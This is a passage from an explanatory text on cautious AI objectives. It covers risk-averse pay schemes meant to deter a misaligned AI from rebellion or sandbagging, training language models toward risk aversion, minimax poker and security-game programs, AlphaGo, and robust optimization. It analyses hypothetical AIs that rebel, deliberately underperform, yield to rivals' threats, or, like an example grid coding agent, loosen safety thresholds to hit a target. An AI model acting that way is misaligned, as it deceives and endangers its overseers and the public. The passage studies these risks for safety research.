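Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI needs to be risk-averse only about its own resources. Its employers can design its pay so that it has a different attitude to risk with their resources, as hedge funds do with their traders. Suppose a fund must choose between a sure profit of $40 million and an even chance of $100 million or nothing. It could promise the AI $22.31 for a profit of $40 million, $69.31 for $100 million and nothing for no profit. With α = 0.01, the AI's expected utility is then 0.2 from the sure profit and 0.25 from the gamble, so it takes the gamble.

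This works because the AI's utility rises in proportion to the fund's profit. But its utility can't exceed 1, so the fund has to set in advance the largest profit it will reward at that rate. On this pay scale, the limit is just under $200 million.

A good pay scheme might even get better work out of an AI with bad goals, which may otherwise sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Suppose a task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that is indifferent to risk would want almost 2% of the universe for doing it, while the AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99.

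Pay is harder to design when nobody can tell whether the work is good. An AI paid to draft an agreement to slow AI development might produce one that looks strong but is easy to evade. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. If that takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633. They also suggest random audits and having another AI criticize the work. All three seem more promising for scientific research than for a contest, where the company may have lost before it learns the advice was bad.

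### Bribes, threats and very capable systems

If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, a competitor could try to buy it too. Thornley and MacAskill answer that this AI cares far more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it stays with its developers even if the outsider offers the universe. Developers can build a record of keeping their promises, and any offer from a stranger might be a test.

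Vulnerability to threats could be a more serious weakness. CARA utility flattens out for gains but falls more and more steeply for losses. An AI with α = 0.01 that has no money but can go into debt would pay about $90 to remove a 1% chance of losing $500, whereas an expected-wealth maximizer would pay $5. It would also turn down a 99% chance of unlimited wealth if that came with a 1% chance of losing $500. A rival that can threaten such losses has an easy way to control it, much as fear of a breakdown in talks weakens a cautious side in bargaining.

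A rival's threats are less dangerous if the AI cares only about its own wealth and can't have less than nothing. The worst a rival can then do is leave it with nothing, which its developers could also do by taking away its pay. The AI gives in only if it thinks the rival is more likely to punish it for refusing than the developers are to catch and punish it for complying. Developers can usually watch it more closely than a rival can. But an AI that cares about something else in the world has no such limit on its losses, and a rival that knows what it cares about can threaten that.

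Fear of large losses could also give an AI a reason to seize control to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips, dislikes red ones, and faces a 20% risk of a disaster that creates 2,000 red ones. A successful rebellion would prevent the disaster, so a rebellion with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of receiving money to spend on blue paperclips. The chance that the disaster happens and the AI has no money to offset it is then only 9.8%, so the AI prefers to cooperate.

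The same fear may lead the AI to disobey an instruction that makes a disaster more likely. An AI that is 90% sure it would receive and spend its pay even in a disaster would accept an instruction that multiplies the risk by about 10, but not one that multiplies it by 1,000. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximizing human welfare without constraints.

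Resources can soften a disaster only if smaller amounts are useful. Critics argue that in a winner-take-all war, resources that fall short of what is needed to win are almost worthless, so even a risk-averse AI would gamble to get enough. Defenders reply that a small chance of softening a defeat is enough to restore its caution. That seems right for most disputes, but it gives little protection if the AI becomes convinced that its contest is winner-take-all.

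No payment can deter an AI that thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay it. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit, but they expect less capable systems to come first, or the same system to be less sure of success earlier in its training. People could pay those systems to admit that they have the wrong goals and to help with research on making later systems safe.

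One worry about this plan is that caution may merely delay a rebellion until it is almost certain to succeed. An early attempt that failed would also give people clearer evidence of danger than a paid confession would. But to get that evidence, people would have to accept a real risk that the early attempt succeeds.

### Training language models to refuse gambles

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) tests whether it does, mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The test questions offer a choice between a safe option, with a good chance of a moderate sum, and a risky one, with a lower chance of a much larger sum.

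Dhoot and colleagues describe the three training methods, which all use low-stakes questions and a target of α = 0.01. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B chose the safe option when the stakes were astronomically high.

| Training | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Imitating 1,000 worked answers | about 65% |
| The same, but with 300 of the questions replaced by exact ties | about 67% |
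| Learning from 600 pairs of better and worse answers | about 46% |

The caution carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, and the training didn't significantly harm the model's general knowledge. The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta. But a model that still takes the gamble a third of the time isn't a reliable safeguard. If its choices were independent, it would refuse ten such gambles in a row about 1% to 2% of the time. The questions are hypothetical, so they don't show what a model would do with a real opportunity.

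Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach caution as a character trait instead of through worked gambles. They wrote 12 versions of a short "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The teacher was a frozen copy of each model with the constitution in its instructions. The model being trained wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations about topics such as personal finance and research budgets, and learned to make its word choices more like the teacher's. The training left out choices between two options with numerical probabilities, so that the test format would be new to the model.

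They trained two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the usual test questions, the Gemma models became about as cautious as their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when the questions came in unfamiliar formats, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained directly on worked gambles. On Gemma, the direct methods did at least as well as character training.

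One of these formats had no menu and asked the model to divide a budget freely. The models trained on worked gambles often put the whole budget on the gamble, like the all-in bettor. They had apparently learned to answer a certain kind of question more than to be cautious. After character training, by contrast, the larger Gemma model answered without doing the calculation and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it would still take a good bet.

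In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to gambles with computing time but more weakly to gambles with lives or a user's money. The weak result for a user's money may be partly what the designers wanted, since under the constitution the model should follow the user's own attitude to risk. An AI would need to separate the user's attitude from its own to manage a company's money boldly and its own cautiously, but the test doesn't show whether the models had learned to do this or had simply failed to generalize their caution.

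Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores. The effects on power-seeking were modest, and the effects on self-preservation varied. The clearest side effect was that all four models developed a stronger preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that preference makes an agent more likely to defect.

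## Poker programs and airport patrols: when the safest strategy is the best one

Unlike a risk-averse agent, which is wary of chance, a minimax player is wary of its opponent. It assumes that the opponent will do whatever hurts it most, and picks the strategy that does best in that case. This is too pessimistic against most opponents, but no other strategy does better against a perfect opponent in a two-player zero-sum game.

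### The minimax theorem and a night guard

Von Neumann's 1928 theorem that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value is an equation about which side commits first. If u(x, y) is a player's average payoff when it uses the random strategy x and its opponent uses y, then:

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

On the left, the player commits to a strategy and the opponent responds with full knowledge of it. On the right, the opponent commits and the player responds. If both choose well, the payoff is the same either way, so responding gives no advantage. A minimax player therefore guarantees itself the same payoff that a full optimizer would get if it could read a perfect opponent's strategy in advance.

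Suppose one guard protects two warehouses, a large one holding $3 million of goods and a small one holding $1 million. Each night a thief raids one of them and takes everything, unless the guard is there. If the guard is at the large warehouse with probability c, a raid on it earns the thief an average of 3(1 − c) million dollars, and a raid on the small one earns an average of c million. The two averages are equal when c is 75%.

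| Time at the large warehouse | Loss if the thief raids the large one | Loss if the thief raids the small one | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 75% | $0.75 million | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| 100% | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

The thief's minimax strategy is to raid the large warehouse only 25% of the time, because it is so well guarded. Against that strategy, the guard loses an average of $750,000 wherever it stands, so knowing the strategy wouldn't reduce its average loss.

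### How poker programs find the minimax strategy

Poker is too large to solve by hand this way. Even heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, has about 14 trillion distinct decision points. Programs approximate the minimax strategy with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes CFR as repeatedly going through the game's decision tree in self-play and assigning a level of regret to each action.

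An action's regret is how much more the program would have earned so far by always taking that action. In the next round, the program chooses each action that has positive regret with a probability proportional to that regret. In poker, it calculates regret at each decision point by averaging over the cards the opponent might hold, and weights the result by how likely the deal and the opponent's play are to lead to that point.

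Suppose the guard and the thief both learn this way, starting with coin flips. The guard moves to the large warehouse, the thief switches to the small one, the guard eventually follows, and the thief goes back. Their strategies keep shifting back and forth, but their average strategies over all rounds approach the minimax strategies.

Suppose neither side could have earned more than ε extra per round by sticking to one strategy throughout. Then a best response to the opponent's average strategy earns the player at most ε more per round than the player actually averaged, and the player's own average strategy earns at most ε less than that, even against the worst attack. The value of the game lies between these two payoffs, so the player's average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε.

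*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) analyses CFR+, a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation that resets any negative regret to zero. In the warehouse game, ordinary regret matching builds up so much negative regret for the small warehouse that the guard doesn't return there until round 9. With the reset, the guard returns in round 5.

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) announced Cepheus, a program produced with CFR+. Its exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it per hand, was just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), or about a cent with a $10 big blind. The paper calls the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would be too short to distinguish that loss from zero with confidence.

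No-limit hold'em, where players choose their bet sizes, is far too large to solve in this way. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, computed a rough strategy for the whole game and worked out later parts of each hand in more detail during play. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, a very large margin, without modelling their weaknesses. ReBeL, a 2020 program from Facebook that learned through self-play and search, also beat a top professional at the two-player no-limit game.

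Beating professionals doesn't prove that a program is close to minimax, though. Polaris, an earlier program from the group that built Cepheus, won a match against professionals in 2008. Researchers later found that a perfect opponent could have won roughly a quarter of a bet per hand from it. The professionals either hadn't found its weaknesses or couldn't exploit them.

### Winning more from weak opponents

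As in matching pennies, playing safe against a careless opponent wins less than exploiting the opponent's mistakes. If the thief always raids the large warehouse, a guard that notices can stand there every night and lose nothing, while the minimax guard still loses $750,000 a night on average.

The minimax guard benefits only when the thief does something that a perfect thief never would. Suppose there is also a shed with $500,000 of goods. The minimax guard never visits it, because the thief can average $750,000 elsewhere. A thief who raids the shed takes $250,000 less than a perfect thief would average, so the guard loses that much less without changing strategy.

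In their 2015 work on safe exploitation, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player can use such gifts to exploit an opponent without giving up its guarantee. After the raid on the shed, the guard can safely spend the next night at the large warehouse. If the thief comes there, the guard loses nothing. If the thief raids the small warehouse instead, the guard loses $1 million, which brings the two-night total to $1.5 million, the same total that minimax play would have guaranteed. Without the shed, the guard receives no gifts, because every raid costs the minimax guard the same amount. Any attempt to exploit the thief then puts the guarantee at risk.

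Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead give their program a fixed exploitability budget. The program counts the opponent's actions and looks for frequencies that differ from equilibrium play by more than chance would likely explain. It builds a conservative model of the opponent from these differences and looks for a strategy that does well against an opponent who partly follows the model and is otherwise free to play anything. Before using the strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from it. If that amount exceeds the budget, the program tries a more cautious strategy.

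They tested this on Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards. Once it had settled down, their program won 6.2 times as much as one that waited for firm evidence and then switched to exploitation all at once. The waiting program never switched against 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread across many decisions. Against one of these opponents, a more aggressive program that immediately played a best response to its model of the opponent did 0.66 chips per hand worse than it would have by playing the equilibrium strategy.

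Another program in the tests used the same estimates as Li and Huang's, but mixed equilibrium play with a best response to its opponent model. Its exploitability reached 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for theirs. The difference matters against an adaptive adversary that pretends to be weak. Li and Huang's limit on expected losses holds even if the opponent knows the program's strategy, because the final calculation doesn't rely on the opponent model being right. But their program has to solve the whole game, which is practical only for small games. It can also take a long time to gather enough evidence to exploit anything.

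### Patrols that the attacker can watch

Someone who watches an airport for weeks can learn the police's habits. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender therefore commits to a random schedule. The attacker observes the probabilities before choosing a target, but can't predict where the guards will be on a particular day. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model. ARMOR schedules road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights.

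Committing first can help even in a tiny game. In one of their examples, a player has two moves, and the first always earns it 1 point more than the second, whatever its opponent does. If both sides move at the same time, the player chooses the first move, and the opponent's best response leaves it with 1 point. If the player instead commits to playing each move half the time, the opponent's best response changes, and the player averages 2.5 points. An agent that always took its higher-scoring move would miss this gain unless it could commit in advance.

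But the attacker may not be watching, and Korzhyk and colleagues asked whether the committed schedule would then be a mistake. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. They prove that when the attacker hits one target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. If guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it, the best committed schedule is also a Nash strategy, so the defender doesn't need to know whether anyone is watching.

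The airport meets this condition, because each checkpoint or dog team covers one target. Under a minor assumption about the payoffs, there is only one such schedule. If E is the attacker's best average payoff against it, the schedule covers each target worth attacking with probability:

(payoff if unguarded − E) / (payoff if unguarded − payoff if guarded)

For the large warehouse, this gives (3 − 0.75)/(3 − 0), or 75%. Targets worth less than E when unguarded, like the shed, get no guard.

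Air marshals don't meet the condition, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In one example, a marshal on a round trip must protect both an ordinary flight and a sensitive one. The defender would much prefer an attack on the ordinary flight. If the marshal takes this trip half the time, the attacker is indifferent between the two flights. If the marshal takes it slightly less often, the ordinary flight becomes the better target and the defender's payoff is about 9.5. If the attacker can't observe the schedule, the only equilibrium has the marshal taking this trip every time. The attacker then chooses the sensitive flight and the defender gets −2.

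Even so, in their experiments with a single attack, the committed schedule was almost always also a Nash strategy. When the attacker could hit several targets at once, the committed schedule was not a Nash strategy in a relatively large share of games, even where each guard covered a single target.

Minimizing the attacker's best payoff is the same as protecting against the defender's own worst case in a zero-sum game, but the two can differ when attackers and defenders value targets differently, as they often do in practice. Suppose one guard covers three targets, and the attacker wants only to avoid capture. Catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender, depending on the target. A defender that prepares for its own worst case guards the targets with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, giving the most protection to the target where a capture is worth least. This guarantees an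 average payoff of about 0.55, which is what the defender gets when the attacker chooses the third target, the least protected. If the defender instead covers all three almost equally, with very slightly less protection at the third, the attacker still goes there and the defender averages almost 1. The defender therefore loses nearly half its possible payoff by preparing for an attacker who wants to hurt it rather than one who only wants to escape.

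### Cautious about the opponent, but not about the objective

A minimax player considers every available action and searches as hard as it can for the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. It is cautious only about what the opponent might do, so it isn't restrained in the way that a quantilizer or an agent with a side-effect penalty is. Libratus, for example, would bet its whole stack on a worthless hand if its calculations favoured the bet, however unusual that bet was among human players.

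Minimax play therefore doesn't correct a mistaken objective. Suppose the owner records the small warehouse as holding $1 million when it holds $3 million. The minimax program still sends the guard there only 25% of the time. A thief who knows the true contents raids it and steals $2.25 million on average, while a correct schedule would have limited the average loss to $1.5 million. If the mistaken objective rewards damage, as it did for the power-grid agent that loosened safety thresholds to prevent outages, a minimax player will do the damage just as any other maximizer would.

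This problem doesn't show up in poker because the number of chips won is exactly what the program should maximize. The success of Cepheus and Libratus shows that planning for a perfect opponent can work extremely well, but it is no evidence that an agent kept close to human behaviour would win. A quantilizer can match their guarantee only if its caps allow the minimax strategy. Training a policy against a worst-case opponent is also optimization, and it too does not correct errors in the objective.

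### More than two players

The minimax guarantee becomes much weaker with a third player, even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails, and anyone who is the odd one out pays $1 to each of the others. If all three flip fair coins, everyone averages zero. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of $1 per round. No strategy guarantees the third player a better average, so its security level is −$1. A player who prepares for the worst case has to treat all its opponents as a single team, even though they may not be working together.

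Pluribus, a 2019 program from Brown and Sandholm, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em by about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. It had no guarantee like that of Cepheus, and its success may depend partly on poker players competing individually. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise for games with several players. Given models of the opponents, the player assumes that each opponent follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. This may give sensible results against real opponents, but they can still hurt the player more than it planned for.

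### When both sides can gain

In games where both sides can gain, planning for the worst may cause the loss it was meant to prevent. In a stag hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag, worth 4 to each, or hunt hares. Someone who hunts the stag alone gets 1, while someone who hunts hares gets 3 if the other goes after the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. Maximin players choose the action with the best worst case, so two of them both hunt hares. Each gets 2, half of what they would have got by cooperating, even though neither wanted to hurt the other.

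In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) show that caution can also help both players. In one of their games, each player chooses x, y or z. The table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the game is the same for both players.

| Own choice | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
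| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If players don't randomize, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play y, which earns each of them 5. A maximin player chooses z because z's worst payoff is 4, compared with 3 for y and 1 for x. Two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. A full optimizer that knows it is facing a maximin player can play x and earn 7 instead of 6, but the maximin player then earns even more, 8.

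Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that mutual maximin can give both players more than every Nash equilibrium only if each player has at least two actions and at least one has three. Where this happens, it usually survives small changes in the payoffs. Their examples therefore don't just depend on carefully chosen numbers, though such games may still be rare.

They also counted outcomes in all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which both players have three actions and rank the nine possible outcomes without ties. A third of these games have exactly one Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. Two maximin players reached that equilibrium in 73% of this third, both did worse than at the equilibrium in 23%, and both did better in 4%. When caution changed the result, it was therefore about six times as likely to hurt both players as to help them, though real contests aren't drawn evenly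 from all possible games. These counts fit Galeazzi and Franke's simulations, in which maximin players died out.

An arms race is one of the exceptions. In a standard model that Hargreaves Heap and Seven analyse, two countries each divide their resources between weapons and production, then split everything produced in proportion to their weapons. Suppose each starts with 100 units. A maximin country plans for a rival that spends all 100 on weapons. That would leave little production to fight over, so the maximin country spends only 41.4 units on weapons. Two countries that maximize their own payoffs end up spending 50 each.

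The results of pairing a maximin country with an optimizer that knows its weapons spending follow from the same formula:

| Country's strategy | Rival uses maximin | Rival optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 58.6 | 49.6 |
| Optimize | 59.4 | 50 |

Two maximin countries get 58.6 each, compared with 50 each for two optimizers. But a maximin country facing an optimizer gets 49.6 while its rival gets 59.4. Although it is far behind, switching to optimization would raise its own payoff by only 0.4 once the rival had adjusted. Each country does slightly better by optimizing, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Without an agreement or some way to punish a defector, both have a reason to optimize, even though both would do better if they both stayed cautious.

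## Go programs that maximize the chance of winning, not the margin

A program can also look cautious because its objective counts a narrow win the same as a large one. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one at Go. It often seemed to play for small, safe wins, but nothing limited how hard it optimized its chance of winning.

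In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each scores the points that their stones occupy or surround. In this match White also got 7.5 points for moving second, so a draw was impossible.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, and then had it improve by playing against itself. In these games, a win in effect counted as 1 and a loss as 0, whatever the margin, so AlphaGo's expected score was its chance of winning. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points over an 80% chance of winning by 20.

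### Giving up points when ahead

In game two, AlphaGo puzzled commentators with seemingly bad moves that gave up points. Irpan (2016), blogging during the match, explained that a game-playing program maximizes its chance of victory above all else. Losing those points didn't endanger AlphaGo's win. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned.

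It is hard to tell from a single move whether a program is playing safe or making a mistake. The professional An Younggil called AlphaGo's move 80 in game one "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo was already winning and was using the move to remove Lee's remaining chances in that area.

Game five is easier to study because *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui's commentary for DeepMind, gives AlphaGo's own estimates of its chance of winning. The estimate was 56% at move 26. At move 58 AlphaGo began an exchange that killed a group of its own stones, but the estimate barely changed. By move 68 the estimate was above 70%. Fan thought the exchange was foolish as a local move, though the dead stones later proved useful. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the match, thought AlphaGo had made a clear mistake in that corner and lost about five points. The exchange may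 simply have been an error that the estimate did not reflect.

Move 100 was a clearer case. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was about 85%, and it played a solid, quiet move instead of protecting its territory in the centre. At move 144 the estimate was 92%, although the gap in points was small. Lee later resigned when he was about 2.5 points behind.

### Lead and spread

A simple approximation shows why giving up points can be worthwhile. Suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its average is the player's expected lead, and its standard deviation is the spread. Then:

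chance of winning = Φ(expected lead / spread)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the average.

| Position and plan | Expected lead | Spread | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, ordinary play | +5 | 10 | 69% |
| Ahead, safer play | +3 | 4 | 77% |
| Behind, ordinary play | −5 | 10 | 31% |
| Behind, gambling | −6 | 20 | 38% |

The leader in the table could give up as many as 3 points to cut the spread from 10 to 4 before its chance of winning fell below 69%. The trailing player could give up as many as 5 points to double the spread without lowering its chance of winning. In an even game, changing the spread doesn't affect either player's chance. No increase in the spread can lift a trailing player's chance above 50%, because its average result is a loss and half of a bell curve lies below the average.

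AlphaGo's estimate late in game five is consistent with this. If it already led by about 2.5 points at move 144, a 92% chance of winning implies a spread of only 1.8 points.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) gives a more general result for contests in which players choose the variance (the square of the spread) but not the average. In its model, a single number measures how far ahead one player is, and both players influence how much that number fluctuates. Each player's payoff at any moment rises with its position, but only up to a limit. In one equilibrium, patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. A player near the top of the payoff scale has little to gain and a lot to lose, and the reverse is true near the bottom.

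The leader can't remove all the risk, because the trailing player is trying to add some. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead, and each side can choose a style of play that contributes a spread of either 3 or 8. If the two contributions are independent, their variances add, and the leader's chance of winning is:

| | Trailing player plays safe | Trailing player gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays safe | 88% | 72% |
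| Leader gambles | 72% | 67% |

The leader does better by playing safe and the trailing player does better by gambling, whatever the other does. The leader therefore ends up with a 72% chance of winning, despite playing safe.

Outside board games, contestants also decide how hard to work. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* (2025) gives the example of a fund manager, who chooses both how risky a portfolio to hold and how much time to spend analysing stocks. A trailing manager may be able to catch up by working harder instead of gambling, an option these calculations leave out.

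### What AlphaGo did when it was behind

AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of game four. Lee then played move 78, which AlphaGo had rated extremely unlikely. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's log of the match, reports that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move. At that point it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply around move 87, and AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves.

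In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. According to an explanation on the news site 9to5Google, a losing AlphaGo tends to play moves that would turn the game around unless the opponent replies at exactly the right place. If the opponent replies correctly, the program loses by more, but its objective doesn't count the margin.

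That explains why AlphaGo gambled, but not why its gambles were so bad. Suppose quiet play would win 10% of the time, while a threat wins if the opponent misses the only good reply and loses otherwise. The threat is worth making only if the opponent misses that reply more than 10% of the time. A professional might miss the reply to an obvious threat one time in a thousand, so a program that forecast its opponent accurately would play quietly.

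A losing position also makes errors in the estimates more dangerous. If 50 moves each have a true winning chance of about 5% and the program mistakenly gives one of them 20%, it will play that one. In a winning position, where several moves have a 90% chance, an error of the same size is less likely to make a terrible move look best. AlphaGo's bad moves in game four were therefore probably a mixture of justified long shots and moves it had overestimated, and the published commentary doesn't separate the two.

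### Programs that also count points

A program that is ahead may also play slack moves because its estimates are imprecise. When nearly every move wins, the differences between the moves' chances of winning can be smaller than the errors in those estimates. The program's choice among the moves is then close to arbitrary, and it may give up points without making its win any safer. The final margin is also a poor measure of how well the program played. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

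*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes a program designed to avoid this. SAI estimates its chance of winning not only at the real score but also if one side had extra points. It fits these chances with an S-shaped curve that has two parameters, which can be written as:

chance of winning with x extra points = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(a + x)))

Here a is the estimated lead and b is how certain the estimate is. Suppose b is 1 and the program must choose between a move that leaves it 5 points ahead and one that leaves it 20 ahead. The first wins 99.3% of the time and the second almost 100%, so a small error could reverse their order. If the program subtracts 15 points from its lead in both cases, the first move almost never wins and the second wins 99.3% of the time, so the program clearly favors the second. SAI has a setting that makes it aim for a large margin in this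 way while still focusing on winning.

At the normal score, SAI's estimates were compatible with those of Leela Zero, a public program modelled on AlphaGo's successor. A follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), moved to a 9×9 board, where SAI beat a professional and, despite a substantial handicap, another player of professional strength. It also made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero. Handicap games are a natural test of this design, because a program that maximizes only its chance of winning has little to guide it when every move seems almost certain to lose. But games on a 9×9 board are short, and these results don't show whether aiming for points would make a program win less often on the full board.

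KataGo uses the score to learn faster. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) points out that a win or loss is a noisy, yes-or-no signal, although the final score and the ownership of each point on the board determine it. KataGo therefore learns to predict the score and ownership as well as the winner. A program that lost by a point after playing well on most of the board can then learn which parts went wrong. In tests, KataGo learned noticeably less efficiently without these extra targets. KataGo also considers the margin when choosing moves, but gives it less weight than winning.

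*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, which takes the score into account, beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single graphics processor. KataGo also included several other improvements, so its use of the score doesn't fully explain that success. AlphaGo and the early versions of SAI are now old, and by 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, although researchers had found attacks that beat it.

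### A capped objective is not a restraint

AlphaGo's objective has a ceiling, because no result is better than a win. A ceiling alone doesn't make an AI safe, because it doesn't limit how hard the AI works to reach it. A satisficer told to find a move with a 90% chance of winning stops when it finds one, while AlphaGo keeps looking for a move with a 91% chance. An agent like AlphaGo could put enormous effort into making a win slightly more certain.

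AlphaGo's play wasn't close to human play. The British Go Association describes move 37 as the turning point of game two, a move that AlphaGo rated highly but that supposedly no human would ever play. A quantilizer based on human games would hardly ever have chosen it. It would also rarely have chosen some of AlphaGo's safest-looking moves, because professionals regarded them as mistakes.

The leader's preference for low variance also depends on results following a bell curve. Suppose a player who is 5 points ahead finds a plan that wins by half a point 95% of the time and loses by 300 points the other 5%. The plan's results vary widely and average out to a loss of 14.5 points. A program that maximizes its chance of winning would still choose it over the safer play in the earlier table, which wins 77% of the time. This is the right choice in Go, where a loss by 300 points is no worse than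 a loss by one, but the same rule is terrible for an agent whose worst defeats hurt other people.

Giving the margin some weight can prevent this. The last column below adds 0.02 per point of average margin to the chance of winning:

| Plan | Chance of winning | Average margin | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, ordinary play | 69% | +5 | 0.79 |
| Ahead, safer play | 77% | +3 | 0.83 |
| Ahead, 5% chance of losing by 300 | 95% | −14.5 | 0.66 |
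| Behind, ordinary play | 31% | −5 | 0.21 |
| Behind, gambling | 38% | −6 | 0.26 |

The agent now rejects the plan that risks a huge defeat, but it still plays safe when ahead and takes an ordinary gamble when behind. The drawback is that, without a ceiling, it always has some reason to seek more points. Designers could avoid this by counting only the size of defeats, if they know how to measure them.

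Without such a correction, a pass-or-fail target can make an agent look careful for a long time. Suppose the utility company's coding agent succeeds if the grid has fewer than ten outages in a year. It has no reason to change the software if there have been only three outages by November, but it has a strong reason to loosen the safety thresholds if there have been nine. The size of the blackout this might cause doesn't affect its score. Tests run while the agent was well below the limit would not have revealed this risk-taking.

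The value of caution to a defender therefore depends on its starting position. A company with secure systems and good backups is ahead of most attackers, so it can accept the inconvenience of delaying new features and removing software it rarely uses. A company whose attacker already controls the administrator accounts is behind. Its best chance may be to disconnect everything at once and rebuild, even though it could lose data and customers.

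An agent that refuses to increase the spread loses nothing in the first situation. In the second, its chance of winning stays at the 31% shown in the table, when an unrestrained agent could have reached 38%. If the restrained agent must also avoid unusual actions, it may be unable to play safe even when it is ahead.

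## Training against an adaptive adversary

A Go program that is ahead can weigh the benefits of caution against its drawbacks because it can estimate how likely each danger is. If an opponent chooses the danger, the designer may have no sensible probability to use. Robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, does not require probabilities. The designer lists the possibilities worth preparing for and picks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, whose worst result across them is best. A minimax poker strategy is the special case where the list contains everything the opponent could do.

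### The price of robustness

Suppose policy A earns 10 in normal conditions and 2 under attack, while policy B earns 8 and 6. If attacks come with probability p, A averages 10 − 8p and B averages 8 − 2p, so B is better once attacks come more than a third of the time. An adversary who can choose when to attack and wants to do the most damage always attacks. A then earns 2 and B earns 6, so B is the robust choice.

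When nobody attacks, B earns 2 less than A. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called this kind of loss the price of robustness in a 2004 paper of that title. In some contests the cautious side avoids this loss. Suppose an attacker gains whatever its victim loses but must spend 3 on each attack. Attacking A brings in 8 and attacking B only 2, so the attacker attacks A and leaves B alone. B then earns 8 and A earns 2.

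Preparing for everything to go wrong at once can be very expensive, so Bertsimas and Sim let planners choose how many simultaneous failures to prepare for. Suppose a factory has ten suppliers, and each is independently late in 5% of weeks. Spare stock to cover two late suppliers is enough in about 99% of weeks, and costs much less than covering all ten. But if a rival can bribe suppliers to be late, it can bribe three in the same week, and the 99% figure no longer applies.

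### Training a second agent to cause trouble

A walking robot can stumble in too many ways for anyone to list. Designers can instead train another agent to look for the worst ones. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced this method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In outline, it works like this:

1. The designers decide what the adversary may do, such as pushing the robot's feet with a limited force.
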